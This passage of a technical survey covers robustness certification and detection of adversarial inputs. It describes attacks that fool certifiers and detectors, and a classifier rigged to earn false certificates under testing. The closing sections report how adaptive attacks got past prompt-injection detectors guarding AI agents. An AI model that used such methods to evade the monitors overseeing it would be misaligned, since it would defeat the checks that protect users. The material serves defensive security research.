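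The small network from earlier shows how this works. It has h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1) and y = 0.3 − h1 − h2, with both inputs between 0.4 and 0.6. To prove y > 0, the verifier assumes the opposite, y ≤ 0, which means that h1 + h2 ≥ 0.3. It then splits the problem into two cases. If x1 ≥ x2, then h1 = x1 − x2 and h2 = 0, and adding up the constraints gives

0.3 ≤ h1 + h2 = x1 − x2 ≤ 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2

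This is impossible, so there is no counterexample in this case. The other case is the same with the inputs swapped.

In larger problems, the verifier may have to multiply each inequality by some non-negative number before adding them, so that all the variables cancel and only a false statement such as 0.3 ≤ 0.2 is left. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. The proof consists of the tree of cases and a list of multipliers for each case at the end of a branch. The checker confirms that the cases cover every possibility and that each sum is a contradiction, regardless of how the verifier found the multipliers.

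The verifier can use rounded arithmetic to find the multipliers. Rounding may leave a small term that should have cancelled, such as 10⁻⁹·x1, but x1 is at most 0.6, so the checker can calculate exactly how large that term could be. If the leftover terms are too large, it rejects the proof. Rounding in the verifier can therefore make the checker reject a proof of a true claim, but a correct checker that uses exact arithmetic will never accept a false claim about the mathematical network. Such a checker would have stopped the attack in which Zombori and colleagues made a solver lose a 1 to rounding, because a false claim has no valid proof.

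Isac, Barrett and colleagues added such proofs to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022). On the ACAS Xu networks, Marabou could produce a proof in almost all cases with little extra running time. However, Zhou and colleagues note that this method is specific to Marabou and can't test most other verifiers.

### The cost of proofs

The main drawback is the size of the proofs. If a verifier splits a problem into 100,000 cases with 1,000 constraints each, it may need to write out 100 million multipliers, or 800 megabytes at double precision. The verifier also derives many tighter bounds, and each one the proof relies on needs its own justification.

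Some of this overhead is probably unavoidable. Verification is NP-complete, so most computer scientists would expect some true properties to have no short proof in any format.

A supplier could also make the proofs longer on purpose. ReluSplitter, a tool made to produce harder benchmarks, rewrites a network into an equivalent one with more neurons that can be either active or inactive, so the verifier has to consider more cases. The two best tools in 2026 still solved all 120 of its problems. A hostile supplier might make the proof too large to produce or check, which would be an availability attack.

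Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, made proofs smaller by removing deductions that the final contradictions don't depend on. Their method works backwards from each contradiction to find the deductions that contributed to it, then looks for any of those that can also be removed. The best version made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and reduced checking time by 30% to 88%, but it added 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time. The smaller proofs still grow with the number of cases.

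The competition doesn't require proofs yet, but the organisers listed this as a long-term goal in both 2025 and 2026. The fastest verifiers use graphics processors and rounded arithmetic, so a checker that repeats their work in exact arithmetic could take much longer than the original run.

### Proving the method once

Proving that a verifier's method is always sound would make it less important to check a proof for every verdict. Researchers usually write such soundness proofs by hand, a slow process they must repeat for each new method. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) automates these proofs. A developer writes the rules for computing bounds in a small special-purpose language, and a program called ProveSound uses an SMT solver to check that the rules are sound for networks of any architecture.

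For example, to check the upper line that linear relaxation uses for ReLU, the solver looks for an input z, with lower bound l and upper bound u, that puts ReLU(z) above the line. If none exists, the line is a sound upper bound for every ReLU in every network.

However, this proves only that the rules are sound, and a program may still fail to follow them. The pooling bug in auto_LiRPA could occur in a program based on sound rules if the code applied the rule for non-overlapping windows to overlapping ones.

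### What a checked proof leaves open

A checker confirms that a set of constraints has no solution, but a program must first generate those constraints from the network and the specification. If the verifier generates them incorrectly, the checker may approve a valid proof about the wrong network. For instance, a verifier could misread how far a pooling window moves and give the checker constraints that contain this mistake. To prevent this, the checker has to read the original files itself, which makes it a larger program with more room for bugs. Even then, the user may have written the specification incorrectly.

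The proof also doesn't cover rounding in the deployed network. Like the formally verified certifier that Murray tested, a proof checker that assumes exact arithmetic can approve claims that are false for that network. To prevent this, a proof would have to bound the rounding errors of the machine that runs the network, which would make the proof even larger.

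## Attacks on robustness certificates issued for single inputs

A developer can run a certifier before deployment, to measure what share of test inputs earn a robustness certificate, or during operation, on each input as it arrives. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) calls these offline and online certification. An offline result describes the test set and may not hold once attackers choose the inputs. Online certification avoids this problem by checking each input before the system acts on it. If the input earns a certificate, the system uses the network's answer. Otherwise the system abstains and turns to a fallback, such as a human operator, a simpler model or a refusal.

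An attacker can try to obtain a certificate for a wrong answer, or to prevent certificates for right ones.

### How randomized smoothing works

Verifiers that compute bounds layer by layer become slower and less precise as networks grow. Randomized smoothing avoids this by treating the network as a black box. It makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common class. The noise is usually Gaussian, so each pixel value changes by an independent random amount drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

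Suppose the most common class has a probability of at least pA among the noisy copies, and every other class has a probability of at most pB. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the most common class then stays the same within a Euclidean distance of

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. If σ is 0.5, pA is 0.90 and pB is 0.06, then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.55), or about 0.71. In a 32 by 32 pixel colour image with values from 0 to 1, an attacker could reach this distance by changing one value by 0.71, or all 3,072 values by about 0.013 each (about 3 levels out of 255).

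With two classes, pB is 1 − pA, and R simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(pA). When the input moves, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. The winning class loses votes fastest if the network's decision boundary is flat and at right angles to the movement. With a vote share of pA, such a boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(pA) away from the input, and the class keeps its majority until the input reaches it. With any other boundary, the class keeps its majority for at least that distance.

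*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes that the method works with any unmodified classifier, because the certificate depends only on the vote shares. But the certificate covers the majority vote, not the original network's answer to the input without noise. It is also probabilistic, because the certifier estimates the vote shares from a sample. Researchers typically use 100,000 noisy copies and accept a 0.1% chance that the estimate is too favourable. If the sample doesn't show with that confidence that pA exceeds one half, the certifier abstains. Even a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies shows only that pA is at least about 0.99993, which limits R to about 3.8σ.

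More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to classify. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2022) tested 500 CIFAR-10 images, and the smoothed classifier was right on 88.0% of them with σ = 0.12 but only 51.6% with σ = 1. Certifying one image took almost 10 seconds on a graphics processor, which is too slow for many online uses. *RRISE* (2026) proposes a faster way to estimate the radius when the same network and noise serve many inputs.

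### Strong certificates for wrong answers

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies smoothing to language models that detect attacks in network traffic. In its tests, the smoothed model withstood simulated attacks more often than the certificates guaranteed. However, those attacks could change each feature of the traffic only by a limited amount. An attacker without that limit can move the input outside the certified ball.

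Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, did this with images. Their Shadow Attack looks for a change δ that a person would hardly notice but that takes the image deep into a wrong class. It minimises

L(x + δ) + λ₁C(δ) + λ₂TV(δ) + λ₃D(δ)

L is low when the network confidently assigns the chosen wrong class to noisy copies of the altered image. The attack averages L over 400 copies, so that most votes go to that class and the certifier issues a certificate. The other terms keep the change inconspicuous. C penalises large average changes in any colour, TV penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, and D penalises changing red, green and blue by different amounts. The weights λ determine how much each penalty counts. The resulting change looks like a smooth pattern of light and shade.

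Such a change can be large when measured as Euclidean distance. An ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Changing every value by one level out of 255 moves the photograph a distance of about 1.5, which is more than the average certified radius in any of Ghiasi and colleagues' tests.

To run Shadow Attack, the attacker needs white-box access to the network. For every image on which the smoothed classifier didn't abstain, the attack found a misclassified version. A stricter variant, which changes all three colour channels equally, succeeded 98.5% of the time. In one example, the classifier classified an altered image of a black swan as a hook. The table compares the average certificate radii for unaltered images and Shadow Attack images.

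| Images | σ | Unaltered | Shadow Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that the false images received larger radii on average. This is true for CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it holds only for the smallest σ. They tried only ten of the 999 wrong classes for each ImageNet photograph, so a more thorough attack might do better. They show example pictures to support their claim that the changes look natural, but they did not test this on human viewers.

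The attack also works on CROWN-IBP, which trains networks to have tight bounds and certifies them without random noise. With ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, about 33% of the attack images received a certificate for a wrong class, while only about 28% of unaltered images received one for the right class.

None of this contradicts the theorem. The certificate for an altered image x′ correctly guarantees that every image within R of x′ has the same class as x′. The original image has a different class, but it is more than R away from x′. Any certificate for the original covers only the ball around that image, and x′ lies outside it.

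A certificate therefore proves only that if somebody made x′ by changing another image by at most R, the classifier gives both images the same class. It can't show that the change was this small or that the class is correct. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, illustrate the second point with a classifier that gives every input the same class with 75% of the votes. Every input would get a certificate with a radius of about 0.67σ, but the classifier would be useless. Research papers usually avoid this problem by counting only certificates for correctly classified test images, but once a system is deployed, the correct classes of its inputs aren't known.

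Cullen and colleagues say that detecting altered images by their smaller radii is only a heuristic, with no theory behind it. It relies on adversarial examples often lying near a decision boundary. Ghiasi and colleagues' results suggest that this method would fail against an adaptive attacker, because a minimum radius would have rejected more of the unaltered CIFAR-10 images than of the altered ones.

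Cullen and colleagues conclude that only the absence of a certificate gives an operator reliable information. They accept that a partial guarantee is better than none, but worry that people who hear the word "guarantee" will neglect other protections. A certificate does force an attacker to make larger changes, which another check may catch if the operator still has one.

Certificates can also help an attacker who can see them. If a certificate rules out a change of class within a distance of 0.5 from the input, the attacker can skip searching any closer than that. An attack by Cullen and colleagues in *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) uses this information. It found the smallest successful change 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median size of the change by more than 10%. They therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

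### Rounding errors in the noise

Rounding can also make a certificate issued by smoothing false. Jin and colleagues tried their rounding attack on a smoothed network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. For each image, they searched for a change that altered the underlying network's answer, then tried 1,000 slightly different roundings of that change. They counted the attack as successful if any of these was no larger than the certified radius and altered the smoothed network's answer. They reported success on up to 21.11% of certified images when each vote used 100 noisy copies, and on up to 4.79% when it used 10,000.

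Voráček and Hein could not reproduce this result and doubt that it shows false certificates. Jin and colleagues used the majority vote in a single random set of noisy copies to judge whether the smoothed answer had changed. If the true vote is nearly even, that majority can change by chance, and each of the 1,000 variants the attacker tries is another opportunity for this to happen. The lower success rate with 10,000 copies fits this explanation, because chance matters less in a larger vote. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how their success rate relates to the method's own probability of failure.

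Voráček and Hein found clearer evidence of a problem by showing that when a computer adds noise to a number, the rounded result can reveal the original number. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding noise of −8.12 to 8.24 gives 0.12, but no noise gives 0.123, because the noise would have to be −8.117, which has four digits. A classifier can therefore test whether a value z could have come from 8.24 by computing (z − 8.24) + 8.24 and checking whether the result equals z. The result is 0.12 for both 0.12 and 0.123, so only 0.12 passes the test.

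They built a one-pixel classifier on this principle. It outputs class 1 if (z − a) + a equals z in floating point, and class 0 otherwise, where a is 210/255 (about 0.82). With σ = 0.5, nearly all of the 100,000 noisy copies of a received class 1, so the standard procedure certified a radius of 1.26 around a. A black pixel, with value 0, is inside that radius, 0.82 away from a, but only 46% of its noisy copies received class 1. Its majority class was therefore 0, which made the certificate false.

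The theorem fails here because it assumes that the noise clouds of two nearby inputs overlap, so that the votes at one input carry information about the other. In floating point, two clouds can look almost identical but share hardly any exact values. For many CIFAR-10 images, Voráček and Hein found a second image that differs by at most 2/255 in any value and whose cloud barely overlaps with the first. The probability that a noisy copy of the first image could also have come from the second was at most about 2 × 10⁻⁷.

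They then extended the trick to whole images by storing a test set in the classifier. It gave each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images the correct class and a certified radius of 3, although each had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. A dishonest supplier could combine this classifier with an ordinary network that handles all other images. The product would then behave normally in use but get impressive certificates when an agency tests it on known images. Voráček and Hein compare this to the diesel cars that detected emissions tests.

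The attacker must control the classifier. Rounding seems to matter much less for ordinary networks, as was also true of the Lipschitz-based certificates Murray tested. Voráček and Hein compared the standard procedure with a repaired one on existing networks and found almost no difference. With σ = 0.25, for example, the standard procedure certified 60.2% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.5, and the repaired one 60.0%.

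The repair replaces each noisy pixel with a whole number on the usual colour scale, extended below 0 and above 255. It draws this number directly, using probabilities computed with exact arithmetic, instead of adding noise and then rounding. The network never receives the low-order digits that could reveal the original value. On the one-pixel example, the repaired procedure certified a radius of only 0.6, which does not reach the black pixel.

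The repair adds almost no time if the certifier generates the noise once and reuses it. A CIFAR-10 image then took 9.87 seconds, compared with 9.82 without the repair. With fresh noise for every image, it took 31.70 seconds, and an ImageNet photograph took 129 seconds instead of 8.65. In an online system, however, reusing noise is a risk because the 0.1% failure probability applies to inputs chosen without knowledge of the noise. An attacker who learned the stored noise could look for inputs on which it produces a misleading vote, so the operator should keep it secret or replace it regularly.

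Jin and colleagues suggest a different repair: rounding outwards at each step of the radius calculation and reporting the lowest possible result. This stopped all their attacks on random linear classifiers, the only models on which they tested it. If applied only to the radius formula, it would not stop Voráček and Hein's attack, because the vote entered into the formula is already misleading.

Smoothing also assumes that the classifier has no memory. Voráček and Hein point out that a classifier could output 0 for its first million calls and 1 after that, which would earn it false certificates without any rounding errors. Anyone who certifies a network from an untrusted supplier should therefore check that it can't store information between calls.

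### Making the certifier abstain

An availability attack can make a certifier abstain without breaking its guarantees. Lorenz and colleagues did this with backdoors that, when the input contains a trigger, make the network's answer impossible to certify rather than forcing a particular wrong answer. In their tests, the trigger was a white 4-by-4-pixel square in the corner of the image.

In the direct attack, the attacker trains the network and supplies it to the victim. Training rewards accuracy and certifiability on normal images and adds a penalty for images with the trigger:

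max(0, min over wrong classes i of (lower bound of the right class − upper bound of class i))

The penalty falls to zero once the upper bound of some wrong class reaches the lower bound of the right class. The certifier can then no longer prove the answer robust. In the indirect attack, the victim trains the network and the attacker only adds images to the training data. These images contain the trigger and have random labels, so the network can't learn a confident answer for them.

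Lorenz and colleagues tested both attacks on handwritten digits, using a certifier based on linear relaxation. The indirect attack used one poisoned image for every 100 normal ones. The direct attack in the table also trained the network to classify triggered images correctly.

| Attack | Victim's training method | ε | Certified without trigger | Certified with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | – | 0.03 | 95.7% | 7.8% |
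| Direct | – | 0.05 | 94.1% | 0.0% |
| Indirect | Ordinary | 0.02 | 86.6% | 15.6% |
| Indirect | On adversarial examples | 0.02 | 91.5% | 15.7% |
| Indirect | For provable robustness | 0.02 | 97.2% | 33.8% |
| Indirect | For provable robustness | 0.05 | 94.8% | 93.6% |

The network from the direct attack classified 98.6% of triggered images correctly, so a tester who measured only accuracy would not have noticed the attack, even on images with the trigger. In a separate test of the indirect attack, adding only 0.5% poisoned data reduced the certified share of triggered images from 88.3% to 8.9%.

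In the last row of the table, the trigger barely reduced the number of certificates, but the network's accuracy on triggered images was poor. It averaged 8.8% across the five values of ε tested with this training method, about what random guessing would achieve. Most of the certificates at ε = 0.05 must therefore have been for wrong answers, so the poisoning caused false acceptances instead of abstentions. Lorenz and colleagues suspect that training for provable robustness taught the network to give arbitrary answers with wide margins.

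On German traffic signs at ε = 0.005, the indirect attack reduced the certified share of images from 82.2% to 40.8% for a network trained for provable robustness. Certification worked poorly on larger networks even without the trigger. At the same ε, a network with six convolutional layers received certificates for only 20% of normal images and 10% of triggered ones. An online system built on this network would send four out of five normal inputs to its fallback.

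The damage depends on what the fallback costs. If the certifier abstains on a share a of inputs, the average cost per input is

cost of the model + a × cost of the fallback

A human review can cost about a thousand times as much as a run of the model, so human reviews soon make up most of the total cost. Suppose an app store receives 10,000 submissions a day and normally sends 5% of them, or 500, to human reviewers. If half of the submissions contain a trigger and the certifier abstains on 95% of those, the reviewers get 4,750 submissions with the trigger and 250 without it, or 5,000 in total. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that an attacker could put the trigger in a popular software library, so that innocent developers would spread it. In another scenario they describe, stickers on traffic signs repeatedly force drivers to take over from self-driving cars.

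If the fallback is a simpler model, the system keeps running but makes more mistakes. An attacker might prefer this, because the simpler model may be easier to fool.

These scenarios are hypothetical. In 2022, Jin and colleagues knew of no deployed system that used certified robustness, and in 2025 Cullen and colleagues still described the research as far from practical use. Lorenz and colleagues tested only certifiers that compute bounds, although they expect similar backdoors to work against randomized smoothing.

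Three existing defences against backdoors had little success. The first removes neurons that are rarely active on clean data. Removing 75% of the neurons in one layer raised the certified share of triggered images from 15.6% to 38.0%, still far below the 90.8% for normal images. The second, Neural Cleanse, looks for a small change that sends all images to the same class. It found nothing because this backdoor has no target class. The third looks for unusually strong responses in the network's output. It also missed the backdoor, whose effect was similar across all classes.

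Lorenz and colleagues want guarantees on how often an attacker can force a system to abstain. Until these exist, they advise operators to build a fallback that can handle the full load, not just the occasional difficult case. This would remove much of the saving that led operators to automate the work. An operator who can't afford such a fallback has to decide in advance whether to refuse the excess inputs, which causes the outage the attacker wants, or accept them without a certificate.

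## Detectors of adversarial inputs

A detector is a second model or a statistical test that runs alongside the main model. It is meant to flag only inputs that somebody has manipulated, whereas a certifier abstains whenever it can't prove an answer robust. The system refuses flagged inputs or passes them to a person. Many researchers expected detection to be easier than building a classifier that resists manipulation, because a detector doesn't have to work out the right answer.

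### Signals of manipulation

The most obvious detector is a trained classifier. Its developer attacks the main network, labels the resulting images "adversarial" and the originals "natural", and trains a second network to tell them apart. Some versions take the image as input, and others take the values inside the main network.

A density estimate needs no examples of attacks. It measures how typical an input is of the class that the network assigned to it. One version takes the values h(x) in the network's last hidden layer and computes

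density(x) = average over training images s of exp(−‖h(x) − h(s)‖² / σ²)

The average covers the training images of the assigned class. A training image contributes 1 if its values are identical to those of x, 0.37 if it is at a distance of σ, and almost nothing if it is at 3σ. The detector flags x if its density is below a threshold.

Consistency tests slightly transform the input or the network and check whether the answer changes. The detector may blur the image, add noise, reduce the number of colours or switch off random neurons (dropout). The hope is that an adversarial example depends on a precise pattern of small changes and is therefore more fragile than an ordinary image.

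### Attacking the classifier and the detector together

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven recent papers and defeated all of them. Their basic attack looks for an image x′ close to x that the network puts in a chosen wrong class t. It minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · max(max_{i ≠ t} Z_i(x′) − Z_t(x′), −κ)

Z_i is the network's score for class i. The second term falls as class t's score rises above the others' and stops falling once t leads by κ, so a larger κ produces a more confident mistake. The attack finds a suitable weight c by binary search.

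To fool a detector as well, the attacker optimises one loss that covers both models. Carlini and Wagner treated "adversarial" as an extra class. If D(x) is the detector's score, which is positive when it flags x, the extra class gets the score

Z_adv(x) = (D(x) + 1) · max_i Z_i(x)

If the highest ordinary score is 10, the extra class gets the top score of 15 when D(x) is 0.5, but only 5 when D(x) is −0.5. The combined network outputs class t only when the classifier chooses t and the detector doesn't flag the image, so the attacker can run the basic attack on it without further changes.

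### Results for three kinds of attacker

Carlini and Wagner first attacked the classifier as if they didn't know about the detector, then repeated the attack with full knowledge of both. The table compares how much the attack had to change an image, measured by average Euclidean distance, with and without the detector.

| Detector | Data | Detected, attacker unaware | Distance, no detector | Distance, full knowledge |
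|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class in the classifier | MNIST | 98.5% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate network, reads the image | MNIST | 98% | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Separate network, reads inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 81% | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Dropout | MNIST | 75% | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Dropout | CIFAR-10 | 95% | about 0.2 | 1.1 |

When the attacker had full knowledge, the attack succeeded 98% of the time against dropout and every time against the first two detectors. The detectors that used a second network were the least effective. The one that took inner layers as input also flagged 28% of natural images as adversarial, although it had caught 99% of images made by simpler attacks.

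Dropout did best, but the CIFAR-10 adversarial images that fooled it still looked no different from the originals. The density estimate raised the distance between adversarial and original images to 3.81 on MNIST, which is large enough for people to start noticing the changes. It was useless on CIFAR-10, because 80% of the adversarial images were more typical of their assigned class than the originals were of theirs.

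Another detector appeared to work on MNIST only because of how the dataset was made. MNIST digits are centred on a black background, so the border pixels are almost always exactly 0. Ordinary attacks change these pixels slightly, and the detector picked up the change. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between normal and adversarial images.

Keeping the detector's parameters secret did not help much. Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half, trained one defended model on each half, and attacked one model using only their knowledge of the other. The attack succeeded 98% of the time against the extra-class detector, with an average distance of 5.3, compared with 5.1 when neither model had a detector.

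The first attack designed to fool both the classifier and the dropout detector failed, because the detector still caught 60% of the images. The attack worked only after the loss was averaged over several copies of the network, each with different neurons switched off. If testing had stopped after the first attempt, the dropout detector would have seemed fairly robust.

### Why developers' own tests were too weak

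By 2020 nearly all developers of new defences tested them with adaptive attacks, whereas almost none had in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used existing techniques to substantially weaken or completely defeat all thirteen defences they examined, which came from leading conferences and included several detectors. In their own tests, the developers had often reused an attack designed for another defence or optimised a loss that didn't match the attacker's goal.

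*The Odds are Odd* (Roth and colleagues, 2019) proposes a detector that flags an image if random noise changes the network's scores too much. Standard attacks are easy to catch this way because some stop just past the decision boundary, where noise often changes the predicted class, and others produce abnormally high confidence, which noise reduces. Tramèr and colleagues instead adjusted the image under attack until its scores matched those of an unaltered image from another class. The detector, which was supposed to catch 71.4% of attacks, caught 17%. When they also averaged the attack over the noise, the detector caught none.

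Another system, which Tramèr and colleagues initially expected to withstand attack, had a separate detector for each class. Its developers tested it with an attack that tried to raise the scores of all the wrong classes' detectors at once, although only the detector for the predicted class matters. Targeting one wrong class at a time reduced the system's accuracy under attack from 30% to 11%, at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

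A third detector, by Hu and colleagues, accepted an image only if it was stable under noise but also close to a decision boundary. Its developers attacked it with a four-term loss that is very hard to optimise, and their code left out a standard step. Tramèr and colleagues made a confidently misclassified image, then used binary search to move it back towards the original until it passed both tests. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0%, and the detector flagged none of the images.

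Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no automated tool can replace an attack designed by hand for each defence. They also warn against using their attacks as a standard test, because for any attack somebody can build a weak defence that stops it.

Developers now often test their detectors against attacks that target the classifier and detector together. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) counts an attack as successful only if it fools both, and *USAD* (2026) and *GraphRectify* (2026) also test against joint attacks. But these developers are testing their own detectors, and independent tests can be less favourable. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025) retested an older detector, AmI, and found that AmI at its default setting could not detect images made with Carlini and Wagner's attack. The paper attributes AmI's excellent published results to the tuning of a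 single parameter.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gave a theoretical reason to doubt strong claims about detectors. Suppose a system with a detector is robust at distance ε around an image x. This means that it accepts x and classifies it correctly, and that it either rejects or correctly classifies every other image within ε of x. An attacker now changes x into z, moving it by at most ε/2. The following procedure always classifies z correctly:

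1. If the system accepts z, return the class it gives.
2. If it rejects z, search the ball of radius ε/2 around z for any image that the system accepts, and return that image's class.

The search always finds an accepted image, because x itself is in that ball and the system accepts it. Any image in the ball is at most ε/2 from z and therefore at most ε from x. If the system accepts such an image, it must classify the image correctly. A detector robust at distance ε thus yields a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2 and never has to reject anything.

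Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. If a sender transmits 0 as 000 and 1 as 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped digits, because it takes three to turn one valid word into the other. The receiver can also correct one flipped digit by choosing the nearest valid word.

Conversely, one can turn a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector that is robust at ε by rejecting any image that has a differently classified image within ε/2 of it. Online certification does roughly this when it rejects every input it cannot certify.

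Step 2 may require searching an enormous number of images, so this classifier would be too slow to use in practice. Tramèr argues that its existence would still be surprising, because it needs no more training data than the detector did, and the evidence suggests that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. But he acknowledges that nobody knows whether extra computation could make classifiers much more robust.

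He used the result to check the published claims of 14 detectors. Adding a detector's false-alarm rate, its miss rate and the classifier's ordinary error rate gives an upper limit on how often the whole system fails. For one detector on CIFAR-10, these rates were 20%, 19% and 5%, so the system should be at least 56% accurate under attack at a distance of 4. By his result, that would imply a classifier with 56% accuracy at a distance of 2, where the best known classifier reached 10%. The claims for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a similar breakthrough, though none of the developers had claimed one. Most of the developers had tested only against fixed attacks.

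Claims backed by proofs, by contrast, matched the prediction of Tramèr's result almost exactly. The best certified classifier he considered was provably right on 39% of CIFAR-10 images at a distance of 4/255, and the best certified detector on 37% at 8/255.

### What the result leaves open

Robust detection may still be possible despite Tramèr's result. People easily recognise slightly altered pictures, so robust classifiers presumably can exist, and robust detectors with them. Detectors may also offer a modest benefit, since a detector may handle alterations twice as large as a comparable classifier can. It may also run much faster than the classifier one could build from it.

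The proof also requires a measure of distance in which two steps of ε/2 never add up to more than ε. The usual measure for adversarial patches, conspicuous stickers that an attacker places in a scene, lacks this property, so the proof does not cover them. Even so, *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found in experiments that adaptive attacks can substantially bypass existing defences, although those that used complex or randomised models held up relatively well. Randomised defences are hard to test, however, so some of that advantage may come from weak attacks.

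Finally, the result concerns an attacker who can find the worst input within a given distance. It doesn't cover how many attempts that takes or whether anyone would notice them. It also has little bearing on prompt injection, where the attacker can usually write any text and doesn't need to stay close to a harmless original.

### Detectors of prompt injection

Many developers use a detector to check emails or web pages for injected instructions before a language model reads them. The detector is usually a small language model trained on harmless text and known attacks, so it is a trained classifier like the ones Carlini and Wagner defeated.

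*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested four such detectors, along with eight other defences against prompt injection or against users who try to get forbidden answers. It tested the detectors on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks for AI agents. A language model wrote candidate injections and revised them after seeing the detector's verdict and confidence score, with up to 800 queries per task. The table shows the results when the detectors protected Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last row is MELON, a consistency test described below.

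| Detector | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the adaptive attack | Median queries to succeed | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |

PIGuard resisted attacks best, but with it in place the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. PromptGuard interfered little with ordinary tasks but stopped few attacks. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the stronger detectors would keep their advantage if they were tuned to an acceptable rate of false alarms.

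The fixed attack was a poor measure of security. It never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a detector, whereas the adaptive attack succeeded 75% of the time. In a competition with over 500 participants, at least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that could be compared, while the automated attack succeeded in 69% of them.

MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by an unrelated one. If the agent takes the same actions again, they probably came from the text it was reading rather than the user's request. When MELON was used to defend Llama 3.3 70B, an attacker who didn't know about it succeeded 76% of the time, and one who knew exactly how it worked succeeded 95% of the time. Another defence, Data Sentinel, checks whether a model can still repeat a secret key after reading the suspect text. Nasr and colleagues bypassed it in every case.

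According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), Zhan and colleagues bypassed eight defences against instructions hidden in external material, with success rates above 50%. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) found that detectors respond more to harmful-sounding content than to injected instructions. A black-box attack that exploited this raised the detectors' miss rate to nearly 100%. Using a general-purpose language model as the detector did not solve the problem, and such a model may follow instructions in the text it is checking.

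Tests of detectors still differ in whether they include adaptive attackers. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) compares detectors using only a fixed set of attack types and excludes adaptive attackers. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) includes an attacker who revises each failed injection after seeing the agent's response.

### Queries, false alarms and logs

A detector may be worth having even if a determined attacker can beat it. Nasr and colleagues consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks. Detectors are also easy to add, because the main model doesn't have to change, and they make attacks take more queries. In the table above, they raised the median from 13 queries to between 20 and 46, excluding tasks on which the attack never succeeded.

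The extra queries matter most if somebody acts on the alarms. Suppose an attacker needs 46 attempts and the detector has only a 10% chance of flagging each one. If these chances are independent, the probability that all 46 attempts avoid an alarm is 0.9^46, or about 0.8%. An operator who logs the attempts and blocks the sender after the first alarm would stop almost every such search.

Detectors can also look for signs that an attacker is searching for an adversarial input. Black-box attacks on image classifiers usually submit many similar images, so a stateful detector stores past queries and flags new ones that resemble them. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that an adaptive attack called OARS could beat its detector only by adding a lot of noise to the image. The detector's developers argue that any other adaptive attack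 would face the same problem. They haven't proved this, and the developers of the 2020 defences also found their own defences convincing.

However, an attacker may not need to send the operator any failed attempts. Anyone can practise in private on a downloadable detector, and Carlini and Wagner's split-data experiment shows that practising on a similar model may be enough. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) includes an attacker who prepares web pages against one agent and reuses them on another without querying it. If the injection is on a public web page, the operator may also have no account to block.

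Investigating alarms also takes a lot of work when attacks are rare, because most alarms can be false. Suppose one input in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of everything else. Out of a million inputs, it catches 90 attacks and raises 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. This is why Carlini and Wagner want developers to report how many attacks a detector catches at a false-alarm rate of 1%, as well as its overall accuracy.

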